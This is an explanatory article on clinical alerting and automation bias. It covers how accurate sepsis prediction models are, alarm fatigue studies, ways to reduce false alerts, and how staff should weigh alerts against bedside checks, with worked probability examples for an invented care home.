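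Epic's own tests gave its sepsis model an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63. This measure is the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. On that definition, a model can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. Wider evidence supports the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled results from 922,754 patients and arrived at 0.65.

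In 2022 Epic released a revised and clearly better model, which health systems can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems and found areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92. When they set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the revised model's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the original's. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

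The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases than it expected, and having fewer alerts might have looked like an improvement. The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour unless they have had a blood count. Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, and these patients made up 30% of the cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there from 60% to about 42%.

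These percentages count each hospital stay once, but a patient may trigger several alerts before she becomes septic or goes home, and staff receive each one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, calculated the figures both ways for 31,951 stays in three Massachusetts hospitals. They used the general version of the revised model, without local training, at a threshold of 25. Counted by stay, 14.5% of alerts were true, or about six false alerts for every true one. When they checked each prediction against the following eight hours, 4% were true, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience, so a buyer should ask for it.

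Whether an alert is true depends on how the event is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained version of a sepsis prediction model for 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases and flagged about a fifth of all encounters, and 11.4% of the flags were true. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, the share of true flags was 6.8% and 5.9%. The best threshold also varied by patient group. For patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, it was 18, which caught 69% of cases but flagged more than a third of those patients. In a care home, if a resident is sitting on the edge of her bed when an alert arrives, the alert is true only if the home counts sitting there as an event.

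### How staff respond when most alerts are false

Accepting a ratio such as 49 false alerts per extra event assumes that staff respond equally well to every alert, however many they get. Laboratory research casts doubt on this. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. They were looking for the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond less to a warning after it has often been wrong. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all of them or none.

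Strict probability matching would reverse the ranking of the thresholds in the care home. If staff answered a random 8.4% of alerts at the lower threshold, 14% at the middle one and 22.2% at the higher one, they would reach about 1.5, 2.2 and 3.1 of the 20 events, so the most sensitive setting would help the fewest residents. Care workers do not ignore alerts at random, and most would surely check on more than 14% of residents who triggered one. But a threshold that ranks best in the calculations may still be worse in practice if the extra alerts make staff slower to answer all of them.

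Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), looked for this slowing at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. The monitors produced 5,070 alarms. Reviewers counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly showed the child's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about a child's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

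The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to an alarm when no clinician was in the room, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child's monitor in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: modelled response time | Ward: modelled response time | Ward: time by which nurses had answered 75% of alarms |
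|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response time was 8.3 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter of responses were slower after 80 or more alarms, taking almost an hour or longer, so the median alone can miss the delays most likely to harm someone.

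Alarm fatigue, meaning a slower or weaker response after many alerts that needed no action, could explain these results, but so could good judgement. A nurse who has just found a loose sensor on several visits to a child has reason to expect the same next time. Because the researchers counted earlier alarms from the same child, they could not separate weariness with alarms in general from knowledge of that child. The sample was also too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) summarises a larger video study at a children's hospital, in which the average response took more than 10 minutes and fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists other influences on response time from the same research, including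 how long nurses had been working, how ill the child was and how many patients each nurse had.

More recent data from adults show a much smaller effect. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed high-severity alarms after a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones after 132 seconds. The time to confirm a high-severity alarm rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour, while the time for a low-severity alarm rose by one second for about every five. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to high-severity alarms even when alarms were more frequent. These times are not comparable with those from Philadelphia, because confirming an alarm is not the same as examining the patient.

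Wearable monitors bring the problem to general wards, where nurses have traditionally taken readings every few hours. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of these devices. Of the 48 that examined alerting, 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff described interruptions, alerts that called for no clear action, and difficulty telling real deterioration from a bad signal. Staff in some hospitals turned alarms off or avoided using them because of past experience. Yet 33 of the 39 studies on early recognition reported a benefit, so devices that overload nurses may also help them notice deterioration sooner. These counts are only a rough guide, because the reviewers did not assess study quality and a small pilot counts as much as a large trial.

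### Why false alerts and misses affect behaviour differently

The theory that false alerts weaken only compliance with alerts, and missed events weaken only trust that no alert means no event, is based on the two predictive values. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains the reasoning, which comes from earlier work by Meyer. Someone deciding whether to act on an alert should consider only its positive predictive value, while someone deciding whether to relax when there is no alert should consider only the negative predictive value. In the care home, an alert at the middle threshold means a 14% chance of an event, however often the system misses events on other nights.

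People only partly follow this logic. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which participants flew a simulated drone while an automated aid watched four gauges for failures. Misses affected only participants' trust that silence meant no failure. False alarms seemed to affect both that trust and their compliance with alarms, but there were too few errors to be sure. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and tracked where participants looked. Frequent false alarms drew their eyes towards the gauges and away from their other tasks, which is what should happen when people expect misses.

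Dixon and colleagues then confirmed the wider effect of false alarms in their experiment with students, which produced many more errors. The experiment also showed that people can compensate well for misses they expect. Students who knew their aid would miss failures caught 95% of those it missed, although they steered worse while doing so.

That experiment was limited because each aid made only one type of error. Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that made both. Sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and before each image a red or green cue indicated whether it was there. When the green cue became less accurate, students complied with the red cue as much as before. But when only 75% of red cues were correct, students stopped trusting the green cues altogether, even though 90% of those were correct. When 95% of red cues were correct, they trusted the green cues again.

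It is unclear why false alerts do the wider damage. The imbalance remained when Wiczorek and colleagues told students about every error immediately, which counts against the explanation that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. People may instead fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, and go back to checking for themselves as soon as they doubt the system. The students would have done better if they had followed the cues without checking the images.

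These results may not carry over to care. The least reliable alarms in the two student experiments were right 56% and 75% of the time, far more often than the sepsis alerts described above. Half the trials contained a real target, whereas events on a ward are rare. Most importantly, students in both experiments learned after each trial whether they had been right. Care staff seldom hear about missed events, so they could easily distrust the alerts yet still assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, which would be the most dangerous combination. Experiments in which participants learn of every miss straight away cannot test for this.

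### Ways to reduce false alerts

Moving one threshold for everyone is a crude remedy. Shaw and colleagues report that hospitals have sometimes cut alerts by more than 90% by adjusting thresholds, averaging readings, or waiting for an abnormal reading to persist. This is an improvement only if true alerts still get through, so a service should count those too.

Setting limits for each person makes sense because a few people often cause most of the alerts. In the Philadelphia study, a typical filming session had 75 alarms, but one child's monitor produced 1,430 in five hours. Better sensors would not always have helped, because 87% of heart-rate alarms on the general ward were accurate and none needed action. This suggests that the limits, which came from four preset profiles based on age, did not suit the children. A care home would have the same problem with a bed sensor that treats every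 resident the same. Personal limits need a review date, because a resident who has always walked safely at night may become unsteady. If staff widen her limit a little each time she gets worse, they could hide a slow decline.

Delaying alerts filters out brief disturbances. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second wait could have prevented most of the alarms, but it would also have delayed every true one and hidden any repeated short drops in oxygen, which can matter in a newborn. A delay suits a measurement that stays abnormal for as long as the danger lasts, but is a poor choice for a bed-exit sensor, since a resident can get up and fall in well under 30 seconds.

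To reduce repeated alerts, many hospitals also mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute for the revised Epic model, it greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alert early on, and the mute then blocks the alert that would have come just before they became septic.

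Grouping alerts avoids this if new information stays visible. A system can gather all the alerts about one patient into a single entry and notify staff again if the patient's score rises. Wong and colleagues suggest adding flagged patients to a sepsis watch list. There are four to eight alerts for each real case over a whole hospital stay, compared with 21 to 35 for each case in the next 12 hours. A list that staff review together is therefore a more realistic use of the score than an urgent call for every alert.

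Tiers allow a service to use more than one threshold. Suppose the care home used both the higher and the lower threshold from the table. A score above the higher threshold would ring a care worker's phone. Over 25 nights there would be 63 of these calls, 14 of them for real events. A score between the two thresholds would go on a list for the next round, and 4 of the 151 entries on this list would be real events. Staff would get two or three calls a night, instead of four or five with the middle threshold alone, and the system would detect 18 events instead of 16. But the response to 4 of those events would have to wait for the round, and staff may stop reading a list on which only one entry in 38 matters. The Swedish results suggest that staff can keep responding quickly to a top tier even when the lower tier has many alerts, provided the top tier stays small.

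Someone also has to decide who may silence an alert or change its limits. In the Philadelphia hospital, nurses needed a doctor's order to change a monitor's settings. If no doctor was free, a nurse who knew that a child's alarms meant nothing had little choice but to ignore them. The alarm messages on nurses' phones contained only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses could not tell a serious alarm from a trivial one without going to look.

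Unrestricted silencing is also risky. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports an intensive care study that classed a response as ineffective if nurses responded late, ignored the alarm, or silenced or disabled it without finding the cause. After nurses received a manual on managing alarms, 53% of responses were still ineffective, down from 61%. A sensible rule would let whoever has just examined the person silence the alert for a limited time, with a recorded reason that the next shift can see. Silencing one alert should not block a more serious one about the same person.

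Staff have asked for similar changes. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) is a review of 50 studies of health professionals' views. Staff in these studies suggested better thresholds, explanations of what each alert means, and feedback. They also wanted fewer "hard stops", screens that block other work until someone responds. A nurse in a hurry can click through a hard stop without going to see the patient.

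## Acting on an alert: checking the person before following or dismissing it

Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in his hospital's emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. As he listened to the crew's report, a sepsis alert appeared in the electronic system. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the charge nurse running the shift told him to take the woman to a room at once, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart examined her and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the usual rapid infusion could put fluid in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her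 blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. The hospital would not comment on the case, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The woman may well have had sepsis, though this is unclear. If she did, the alert was correct and Hart was objecting only to the treatment that the protocol attached to it. Anyone who follows an alert is deciding both that the person is in danger and that the standard response suits her, and a worker can be right to accept the first judgement but reject the second.

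### From the alert to the decision

Suppose a care worker's phone buzzes at 3 a.m. because a bed sensor has registered restlessness and fast breathing. A sensible response has six steps:

1. Go to the person. If she is hard to wake or struggling to breathe, the worker calls for help immediately and leaves the other steps until later. A home-care worker who is miles away can telephone and listen for breathlessness or confusion, or ask a neighbour to look in.
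2. Look for evidence the system did not use. The sensor registers breathing and movement. The worker can feel whether the resident is hot, ask whether she is in pain, and remember that she left her supper.
3. Form a view and put it into words, such as "she's hot and muddled, and she wasn't this afternoon".
4. Compare that view with the alert. If they differ, the worker looks for a reason, such as a slipped sensor or an illness that affects breathing before it affects how someone looks.
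5. Act, weighing how likely the danger is against the harm that the response could do.
6. Record the reason, including what she checked and when someone will look again.

The fifth step explains why Hart hesitated over fluids but not over examining the patient. Taking a second set of readings is almost harmless, so a weak suspicion justifies it, but giving a large volume of fluid needs stronger grounds because it can injure someone whose kidneys cannot remove it.

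Staff at the bedside can easily notice much of the evidence that a monitoring system lacks. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that models working from electronic records miss how patients answer questions and how they walk. Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health, gave the example of BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Managers told nurses on her unit that it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe would look for early signs such as slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the device measured. The hospital tried it for about a year and decided against it because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

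Nurses' general unease can also be a sign that a patient is deteriorating. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four adult hospital units scored their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. There were 169 serious events over 31,159 patient-shifts, and the scores predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The study does not show how much nurses' worry adds to the vital signs, since the vital signs may be what worried them.

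Visiting everyone who triggers an alert takes time away from other people. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk.

At Yale New Haven Hospital, a separate team does part of this work. *Examining the Role of AI in Changing the Role of Nurses* describes nurses with critical care training who receive an alert on their phones when the Rothman Index, a score calculated from the electronic record, suggests that a patient is deteriorating. They read the record, examine the patient "as needed" and work with the ward nurses. A visiting nurse can look at the patient afresh, but she doesn't know how the patient was yesterday. The index also uses the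 ward nurses' assessments, so if she reads the record without examining the patient, she is mostly reviewing evidence already included in the score.

### What a bedside check adds to an alert

In the invented care home used earlier to compare thresholds, the middle setting gave 16 true alerts and 98 false ones. The odds that an alert was true were therefore 16 ÷ 98, or 0.163, which is a probability of 14%. A bedside finding changes these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is in real events than in false alerts:

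- New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio
- Probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

If the worker finds something that is five times as likely in real events as in false alarms, the odds of a real event rise to 0.82 and the probability to about 45%. A reassuring finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.2 lowers the odds to 0.033 and the probability to about 3%.

A worker would achieve these ratios without exceptional skill if her impression at the bedside were right five times out of six, both for residents in danger and for those who are not. The table shows what would happen if she checked every alert over 250 nights, ten times as long as in the earlier example.

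| What the worker finds | Real events | False alerts | Probability of a real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Something worrying | 133 | 163 | 45% |
| Nothing worrying | 27 | 817 | 3% |

If staff check the person before acting on an alert, they miss 27 of the 160 events and give 163 unnecessary full responses. They would miss all 160 events if they dismissed every alert without looking, and would give 980 unnecessary responses if they gave every alert the full response.

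Staff should call a nurse or doctor after a worrying finding, even though a false alert is still slightly more likely than a real event. A resident with a reassuring finding is at only slightly more risk than the 2% any resident faces on an ordinary night in this home, so the worker can reasonably go back to her other tasks. She should also arrange to check the resident again, because 27 of the people who seemed fine were not.

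The alert also raises the probability of a real event considerably. If the worker found the same worrying sign in a resident without a monitor, that probability would be only about 9%. It is 14% with the alert alone and 45% with the alert and the sign together.

### When the worker and the system use the same evidence

This calculation works only if the finding adds new information. The likelihood ratio has to hold among people who have already triggered an alert, not among residents in general. Suppose fast breathing set off the alert, and the worker then reads the same fast breathing on the sensor's display in the room. She would see it after every such alert, true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%, though she may well feel surer.

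Partial overlap is probably more common. If she judges mainly by the resident's breathing, she might be worried by five-sixths of the real events but also by 60% of the false alerts. The ratio is then about 1.4, and her worry raises the probability only to 18%. Counting the breaths herself would still help her catch a faulty sensor. To learn whether fast breathing means illness, she needs different evidence, such as the resident's temperature or a conversation with them.

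An error in a resident's record can affect both the model's output and a care worker's judgement. If someone has wrongly entered "usually confused", the model may fail to account for the resident's confusion, and an agency worker who reads the notes may ignore it too. The resident's daughter could correct both mistakes by telephone.

The CONCERN score has a special form of this problem because it uses the extra checks and comments that nurses make when they are uneasy. Its lead researcher, quoted by Columbia University Irving Medical Center, says it makes nurses' "expert instincts visible to the entire care team". That is useful to a doctor who has not spoken to the nurse. But if the nurse visits a patient twice because she is worried and the icon then turns yellow, the icon partly reflects her own worry. She would be wrong to treat it as independent confirmation, and so would a doctor who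 has already heard her concern.

### What wrong advice does to judgement

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested how AI predictions affect nurses' judgement of deteriorating patients. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025 and describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale up to 10. They did so under four conditions:

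- no AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

All four showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated patients who had an emergency from those who did not. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

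Performance can decline by more than 100%, as an invented example shows. Suppose people without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline reverses it, so that people are slightly more worried about the patients who are safe.

Some cases that participants found easy on their own were difficult for the algorithm. When participants saw its misleading predictions, they consistently got these cases wrong. Follow-up analyses suggested that they did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, so the researchers do not attribute the results to lack of effort or to people knowingly leaving the decision to the AI.

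Nearly all the participants were students, mostly undergraduates. They worked at a screen and could not visit the patient, so they had little evidence beyond the kind of data an algorithm uses. The experiment is therefore a good test of how staff decide when they monitor patients remotely or work from the record. Nurses who go to the bedside may be less likely to follow a wrong prediction, but the study did not test this.

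Wrong automated advice can also mislead qualified staff. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 223 doctors and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about ten, which would raise a person's accuracy from 50% to 91%. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate, although more experienced participants were less susceptible.

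Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. When the AI's prediction was wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without seeing it and 50% of the time after seeing it.

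The remaining evidence comes from work with images. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. But one common genetic test uses a cutoff of 25%, and when judging whether images were above or below it, the experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to its correct one 29 times.

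Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is the 38 spoiled answers out of 560 estimates. The rate would be higher if it counted only the cases where the AI was wrong. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 may reflect the ordinary inconsistency of people estimating the same image twice. A ten-second countdown did not make spoiled answers more common, but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28. This is a reason for concern about busy shifts, although judging a tissue image is very different from judging a person one knows.

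Face matching is even further from care. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 members of the public, who decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI's predictions were right about 93% of the time. In the first experiment they improved overall performance, but when they were wrong, people did worse than without them. Telling people that the AI was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy made no significant difference to how they handled its errors. Participants had only the photographs to consult, and mistakes had no consequences, so they may have agreed with the AI more readily than a care worker would.

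On average, the people in these face-matching experiments did no better with the AI than the AI did alone. A formula in Tajima's paper helps to explain why. If a worker follows the system with probability R, the system is right with probability A, and she is right on her own with probability P, then:

Error rate = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − P)

Suppose an alert system is right 90% of the time, a care worker is right 80% of the time, and she follows the system in 70% of cases, regardless of whether it is right. Her final decisions will be wrong 13% of the time, which is better than her 20% alone but worse than the system's 10%. Changing how often she follows it only moves her error rate between 10% and 20%. To do better than the system alone, she has to follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and for that she needs evidence or knowledge that the system doesn't have.

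Experienced doctors seem able, to some extent, to judge advice before following or dismissing it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians chose fluids and drugs to support blood pressure in up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had rated every option beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without AI and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single AI recommendation. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

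The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the AI helped. It does show that experts given poor advice can still choose better than the advice. When the recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a neighbouring treatment, such as slightly more or less fluid, and these choices were much more often optimal than those further away. However, the recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose the exact treatment it named, and this effect was not significantly weaker when the advice was poor. The physicians were choosing among treatments and spent a median of almost two minutes on each case. A care worker deciding whether an alert is true has less room to adjust the advice.

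### Judging first

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for over-reliance into those that encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and its reliability. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's output is a remedy of the first kind, and has had encouraging results so far.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, researchers randomly assigned trainee teachers to plan a lesson before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Those who planned first were more accurate, and nearly all of their advantage came from cases where the AI was wrong. Those who saw wrong advice first did worse than a group with no AI. Planning first may help because it gives people something to compare the recommendation with, so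 they notice when it does not fit the facts.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports similar results for legal verdicts. When the AI was wrong, participants who gave their verdict before seeing its answer were closer to what the testimony supported. When the AI was right, seeing its answer first seemed to help in a small experiment, but the difference was not significant in a larger one. Judging first may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when the AI is right, but it takes time, and people who have committed to a view may be reluctant to give it up.

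None of these participants were care staff, and unlike them, a nurse cannot judge a patient before seeing the alert if the alert is what brings her to the bedside. A service could get part of the benefit by sending her a message to see the patient now, and showing the score and suspected diagnosis only when she taps it. This would suit a risk score that changes slowly, but would work badly in a cardiac arrest, where the nurse needs to know what to bring. When staff look up scores on a list, they could record their own level of worry first, as the nurses did in Romero-Brufau's study.

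### Showing uncertainty

Showing the system's doubt did little to help people spot its errors in the third face-matching experiment. Kokje and colleagues added a similarity percentage to the AI's verdict of "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy rose by about one percentage point overall, and people did no better when the AI was wrong. The percentages for wrong verdicts tended to be close to the cut-off, which could have warned people, but they did not make good use of this information. They relied on the AI more and became more certain of their answers.

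In an earlier study by Mueller and others, which Kokje and colleagues discuss, people saw only the similarity score, without a verdict. Their answers were less biased, though no more accurate overall. People may take a number beside a verdict as support for it, whereas with only the number they are left to reach their own conclusion. An alert that combines "High risk of sepsis" with "62%" could have the same weakness.

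A system can also withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. Jabbour and colleagues hid the wrong predictions from about half their clinicians and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. This restored part of the accuracy that clinicians had lost by seeing wrong predictions, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated, especially if they had not used AI in their work before. They had all ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction could be either positive or negative for the condition, but some may still have taken it to mean that nothing was wrong.

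The benefit in practice would probably be smaller, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A working system can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong.

### Why explanations can increase over-reliance

Nurses often ask for alerts to come with explanations. Beebe described BioButton's alerts as vague because they flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics. Showing which variables were involved, as Limongi proposed, would have helped her decide what to check. But explanations have protected people from wrong advice less well than one might hope.

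In the Ohio State experiment, adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which, according to Ohio State University, overwhelmed the annotations even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The university's research institute concludes in *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) that explanations did not consistently offset the harm from poor predictions. The pathologists in Rosbach's study also had explanations (example images and marked cells), but still gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own.

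Explanations can make over-reliance worse. People may assume that software is competent because it gives reasons, and Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were misleading. An explanation can also feel like a second opinion, but it usually draws on the same data as the prediction and so adds no independent evidence. If an alert lists a fast pulse and a high temperature, a nurse who finds both on the chart has confirmed only that the software read the chart correctly, not that the patient has sepsis. The list also directs her attention to those readings and away from anything missing from the model's data, such as a catheter below the collarbone. When she is busy, she may read the reasons instead of looking at the patient.

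An explanation is more useful if it gives staff something to check. From "Breathing rate 28 for the past hour, bed sensor", a care worker knows to count the person's breaths and check whether the bed sensor has slipped. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, researchers tracked the eyes of people reading 24 chest X-rays with AI advice that was wrong for six of them. They report that explanations readers could verify helped them check the image itself. However, people can look carefully in the right place and still agree with a wrong answer.

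Vaguer advice does not necessarily make people think harder either. Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to reason more independently if they saw several options to consider, or a list of treatments to avoid, instead of one recommendation. Physicians' choices were optimal 56.3% of the time with the single recommendation, 47.9% with options to consider and 42.9% with treatments to avoid. The difference between the single recommendation and the list of treatments to avoid was statistically significant. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, while a few who saw the single recommendation wrote that it made them think again about the patient. This suggests that a clear care alert that staff can disagree with may work better than a hedged one they have to decipher.

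### Dismissing a true alert

Most experiments on wrong advice concern people who follow it. There is less evidence about staff who dismiss good advice, and a survey that divided 239 Romanian nurses into over-trusting, balanced and resistant groups shows how hard this is to study. As *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* explains, the researchers grouped the nurses by alert fatigue, moral distress (knowing the right thing to do but feeling unable to do it), mental workload, sleep, resilience and how safe they felt speaking up, not by their trust in AI. They then named the groups based on their scores on separate questions about trust. The "over-trusting" group is the least strained and the "resistant" group the most, so the group sizes are a poor guide to how many nurses trust alerts too much or too little.

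The survey also measured only intentions, and fewer than a fifth of the nurses had received any formal introduction to the AI tools, so many may have been expressing a general attitude to AI. In one of its written scenarios, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse rates how likely she would be to dismiss the alert and proceed with her plan. If she has just examined the patient, dismissing it may be the right decision, so a high score on this scale does not necessarily mean under-reliance.

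With those limits, the survey suggests where to look for wrongful dismissals. Alert fatigue had the strongest link with the intention to override. On a scale of override intention from 8 to 40, nurses with low alert fatigue averaged 9.4 and those with high alert fatigue 18.9. Part of this link arises because the fatigue questionnaire included items about dismissing alerts without reading them fully. Even the most fatigued group averaged below the middle of the scale, so the typical nurse in it was not planning to override most alerts. Moral distress accounted for about a third of the link, and this part was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up in their teams. A nurse who cannot openly question an alert may ignore it instead. But because the survey took place at a single point in time, it is just as possible that nurses who distrust the system find its alerts more tiring.

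If a manager sees many overrides, it makes more sense to ask staff to check the person before dismissing an alert than to demand fewer overrides, which would put pressure on Hart as well as on the nurse who dismisses alerts unseen. In the invented care home, the chance that something is wrong is 14% when an alert is dismissed without a visit and about 3% after a reassuring check. The note should then show that the check took place. "Patient stable", chosen from a menu, could be entered without a visit. "Woke her, knew the day, pulse 84 by hand, sensor had slipped, will look again at 4" takes a little longer to write, but it gives a colleague something to compare with what she finds at four o'clock.

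## Watching people the system has not flagged

In the invented care home used earlier to compare thresholds, the middle setting gave no alert on 886 of 1,000 resident-nights, and nothing went wrong on 882 of them. A care worker who assumes a resident is safe because there has been no alert will be right 99.5% of the time. But 4 of the home's 20 emergencies, a fifth of the total, happened on nights without an alert.

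Staff mostly experience silent nights that were safe. When a resident has had 100 nights without an alert, there is about a 64% chance that all of them were safe, so a worker can look after someone for months without seeing the system miss anything. Her trust is likely to grow with each safe night, although the system still misses one event in five. If she then checks on the resident less often, she is also less likely to find a missed event that would show her the system is fallible.

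### What rounds add to alerts

Suppose staff going from room to room without any alerts find 12 of the 20 events in time to help. The table compares this with four ways of using a system with 80% sensitivity.

| Practice | Events found | Events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds alone | 12 | 8 |
| Alerts plus rounds, staff act on every alert | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Alerts plus rounds, staff act on half the alerts | 15.2 | 4.8 |
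| Alerts instead of rounds, staff act on every alert | 16 | 4 |
| Alerts instead of rounds, staff act on half the alerts | 8 | 12 |

With both alerts and rounds, the system misses 4 events and rounds find 60% of those, leaving an average of 1.6 missed. If alerts replace rounds, the home misses fewer events than with rounds alone only when staff act on more than 75% of the true alerts. Rounds also limit the harm from ignored alerts. When staff act on half of the true alerts, keeping the rounds cuts missed events from 12 to 4.8.

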